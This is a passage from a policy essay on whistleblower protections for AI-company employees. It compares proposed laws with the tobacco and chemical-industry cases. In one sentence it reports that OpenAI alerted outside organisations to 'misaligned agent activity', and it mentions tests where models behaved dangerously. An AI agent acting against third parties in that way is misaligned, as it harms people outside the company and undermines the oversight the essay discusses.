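Companies also worry about trade secrets, but on this point the proposed protection for employees may be too weak. The immunity in the federal trade secrets law doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. Under the Senate bill, a company couldn't fire an employee for reporting such a danger to a regulator, but it might still sue the employee for revealing a trade secret. The employee could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, but it would be simpler for Congress to extend the immunity to these reports.

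A third objection is that risks from AI are so speculative that the Labor Department would end up judging scientific disputes. The inspector general who investigated the EPA scientists' complaints avoided this by asking why managers had punished them, without deciding who was right about the chemicals. The department could mostly do the same, but it would still have to decide whether an employee's belief was reasonable, and its investigators have no obvious expertise in AI. The word "specific" should exclude the vaguest claims, so Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade would probably not qualify without evidence about a particular system or decision.

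Joshua Achiam worried that companies would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive discussions. Some employers seem to have reacted badly to limits on confidentiality agreements, since startups hired fewer women after states restricted agreements that hid harassment. An AI developer could also narrow SB 53's protection by giving fewer people formal responsibility for safety incidents. A law that covered all employees would remove that incentive. Secrecy can also make staff less candid. Purdy said the instruction at 3M not to write down concerns had stifled discussion. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger at AI companies.

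### Where the comparison with tobacco and chemicals weakens

Lawsuits by injured people and by states brought to light most of the tobacco archive and DuPont's most important secrets. Nobody can sue over an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened, so employees may matter more in AI than they did in tobacco. But by early October, Nolan reported, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity", and some of them may have grounds to sue. The SAFE AI Act would make such lawsuits easier by holding developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If some of those cases reach discovery, the public could learn a good deal without any whistleblower.

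Many AI dangers are not yet illegal, but this weakens the comparison less than one might expect, because selling cigarettes and PFOS was legal too. The evidence is different, however. 3M had dead rats and blood measurements when it decided what to tell the EPA, while an AI researcher may have only a test in which a model behaved dangerously under artificial conditions. Reasonable people will disagree more often about what such a test means.

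Evidence about AI also goes out of date much faster than evidence about chemicals. A 1979 warning about PFOS was still useful twenty years later, because the chemical had not changed. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and its managers can say the new version has fixed the problem. OSHA's investigations often last for months, and under the Senate bill an employee would have to wait 180 days before going to court. By then, the reported model may no longer be in use. SB 53's quick court orders suit AI better, though they protect the employee's job and do not stop the model's release.

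Security risks make the case for going to the press weaker for AI than it was for tobacco. When Wigand told the public about coumarin, only the company stood to lose. A researcher who publishes the exact method for getting a model to design a pathogen could cause the harm she fears. Most criticism of a company's safety decisions does not carry this risk, because a journalist can report it without the method.

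Finally, AI researchers can find other work far more easily than Wigand could. He ended up teaching high school, while a researcher who leaves OpenAI may get an offer from Anthropic within weeks. AI staff should therefore worry less about losing salary, and the Senate bill's double back pay may be worth little to anyone who soon earns as much elsewhere. They have more to fear from losing equity, or from a reputation that makes the few companies doing similar work reluctant to hire them. The Senate bill forbids an employer to blacklist its former staff, but it doesn't clearly stop a different company from refusing to hire them.

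Being able to change jobs easily can also make silence more attractive. Purdy stayed at 3M for months to argue about a measurement. A researcher with several job offers may leave instead, and the company then loses the person most likely to object.
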